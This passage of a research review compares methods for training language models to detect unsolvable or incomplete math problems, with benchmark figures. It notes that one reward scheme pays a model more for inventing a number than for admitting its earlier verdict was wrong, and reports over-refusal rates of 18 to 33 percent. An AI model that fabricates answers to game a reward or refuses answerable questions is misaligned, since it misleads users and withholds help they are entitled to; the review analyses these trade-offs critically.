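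The other output, "beyond my capabilities", receives a reward proportional to τ − β, where β is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that were correct and τ is a target that rises during training. With a target of 0.6, for example, the reward is positive if two of eight attempts are correct and negative if seven are.

Overall, Qwen3-4B's detection of impossible problems rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. However, most of the test consists of puzzles, such as mazes with no way out or four numbers that can't make 24. The math problems come from the AIME, and a model made them impossible by inserting contradictions, not by deleting conditions. On these problems, detection rose from 14.8% to 40.4%, while accuracy on the intact versions barely changed (67.9% to 69.6%). Qwen3-4B's detection rate was then about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2's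 (40.3%) and slightly below that of GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort (42.5%).

On math problems, the final Qwen3-4B never gave the output for problems beyond its ability, even though it failed about 30% of the solvable AIME problems. It gave that output mostly on puzzles about routes through a network.

### Leaving the check to a solver

VCSearch, the solver-based detector by Tian and colleagues, needs no training. A language model first drafts a list of variables and constraints for the problem, then goes through the variables one at a time and revises the constraints that mention each one. A constraint solver runs on the old and new lists, and the model compares the results and keeps the better list. If the final list has a valid solution, the model solves the problem as usual. Otherwise, the system rejects the problem.

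This step-by-step revision makes the translation much better. On PMC's problems with missing conditions, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters rejected 92.6% using VCSearch, compared with 61.9% when it translated each problem in one go. Accuracy on well-defined problems also rose, from 61.5% to 77.8%. The method needs a good first draft, because without one the system rejected more defective problems but solved only 22.8% of the well-defined ones.

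The advantage over simpler methods is less certain. Tian's group report that VCSearch improves rejection by at least 12%. The next-best method on missing conditions, a prompt to write a Python program, has a printed average of 80.0%, but the four figures behind it average 86.3%, so the row contains a mistake. If the four figures are correct, VCSearch leads by about six points overall and by only 1.3 points on problems made from GSM8K (83.5% against 82.2%).

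Their combined score for mixed sets of problems also gives too much credit for rejecting problems. It awards a full point for rejecting a defective problem or solving a well-defined one, and half a point for rejecting a well-defined one. On an even mix, a program that rejected everything would score 75 out of 100. VCSearch raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 65.9 to 74.0.

A solver can check only the constraints it receives. Tian and colleagues noticed that a DeepSeek model tended to set missing quantities to an initial value such as 0, which hides the gap from the solver. Translating a problem into constraints can also create a defect. One of their prompts shows constraints for a house that cost $130,000 including repairs and is now worth only $100,000. One constraint requires that profit not be negative, which contradicts the others. Without it, the answer would be a loss of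 $30,000.

### Rewarding a question

In August 2026, Tong and colleagues designed a reward that favors questions over refusals. On incomplete problems, their method gives 1 point for asking about the missing premise, 0.6 for an answer in terms of an unknown and 0.3 for simply abstaining. It subtracts 0.3 points for a stated assumption and 1 point for an unstated one. About 30% of the training problems lacked a premise.

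They compared this with a reward like Shi's, which credits only "I don't know" on an incomplete problem. On their own benchmark of 274 human-checked problems, Qwen3-14B scored 57.2 with the graded reward and 49.4 with the simpler one, and Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 and 48.7. Qwen3-8B's three-point lead is modest, and the benchmark ranks behaviours the same way the graded reward does, so a model that always refuses can't score very well. The models learned to abstain early in training but learned to ask questions or give formulas only gradually.

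The graded reward also lowered accuracy less than the simpler one did. Qwen3-8B solved 93.9% of GSM8K after ordinary training on solvable problems, 91.5% after training with the graded reward, and 88.0% after training with the simpler one.

### Gaps that appear late

The missing number of slices in Jenny's pizza is obvious without any arithmetic. Other missing conditions take work to find, but Judge-Then-Solve requires the model to judge whether a problem can be solved before it does that work.

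The blackboard problem shows two ways this could go wrong. Even the intact version doesn't say how many numbers were on the board. A model checking for missing information could therefore label it unanswerable, although the count can be worked out from the average and the starting number. In the incomplete version, a model might treat the starting number as determined by the average too, label the problem answerable, and find after some algebra that four answers fit.

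If a model declares an unanswerable problem answerable and then abstains, it gets 1 point for format, nothing for consistency and no task reward. If it instead picks a number, such as 37, and presents it as the answer, it gets 2 points, give or take 0.1. The training therefore teaches the model to stick with a mistaken verdict. Letting the model revise its verdict partway through would remove this incentive.

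In an ablation, Gu's group trained versions with the same kind of warm-up and length reward but no opening verdict. Qwen3 detected 78.0% of the gaps without the verdict and 72.9% with it, as one would expect if some gaps only emerge during the solution. But without the verdict it acted less reliably on the gaps it detected and abstained slightly less often (69.2% compared with 72.4%). In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the verdict improved detection as well, from 67.9% to 88.7%. Each version comes from a single training run, so the five-point difference in Qwen3's detection could be chance.

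Checking the wording can also miss a contradiction that appears only when the original problem is solved. One of the altered AIME problems from Peng and colleagues concerns the greatest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The edit adds the condition that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7, where Q and R are the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 first worked out that N is 5694, so Q + R is 5 + 694 = 699. It then found that 5694 leaves a remainder of 3 and 699 a remainder of 6, and labeled the problem unsolvable.

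UnsolvableRL allows for such cases because the model gives its verdict at the end, and the probe method does because it keeps checking as the trace grows. SURE doesn't penalise a late discovery, but it does penalise an early suspicion that proves unfounded. If a model notes in the third of 40 sentences that the length of the list isn't given, and then solves the intact blackboard problem correctly, it earns 0.54, compared with 0.50 for a wrong answer with no such remark.

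### Choosing between them

The studies used different tests, so the figures below show the size of each method's trade-off but can't be used to rank the methods. For VCSearch, "before" means translating the problem in a single pass.

| Method | Model | Declined when it should | Correct on solvable problems | Defects in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and instruction | Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% | Mixed |
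| Judge-Then-Solve | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21% → 72% | 98% → 88% | Missing information |
| SURE | Four models, 4B to 8B | up 17.5 points | down 3 points | Mixed |
| UnsolvableRL (AIME problems) | Qwen3-4B | 15% → 40% | 68% → 70% | Contradictions |
| VCSearch | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62% → 93% | 62% → 78% | Missing conditions |

The only direct comparison is between SURE and the probe method. In that test, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that SURE declined to answer 18.4% of the answerable questions and the probe method declined 33.3%. Even the lower rate would annoy people who mostly ask complete questions.

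It is also unclear how well the methods transfer to unfamiliar gaps. SUM and UMWP share most of their categories of defect, so the probe's success on UMWP is only limited evidence of transfer. Gu's group trained mainly on mathematics and also tested on history, science and medicine, but their main results combine all the subjects. UnsolvableRL raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate on two unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, from 69% to 87% on one and from 0% to 16% on the other. However, the model solved only 9% of the solvable puzzles of the first kind, so some of its success there may come from calling puzzles unsolvable too readily.

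Tong and colleagues came closest to testing whether training on one kind of missing condition helps models with another. They trained models on problems in the style of *TREECUT*, problems derived from SUM, or problems from their own pipeline. Their own problems gave the best score on their benchmark, which the same pipeline produced. This suggests that models partly learn to recognise the kinds of missing condition they were trained on.

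All of these experiments used open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, and none of the papers reports that a developer has built its method into a commercial model released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got perfect scores on Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems, but we can't tell from the scores what kind of training produced them. People who use such models through a website or API can't read the activations or change the reward, but they can ask the model to check for missing information first or have it write out the constraints for a solver.
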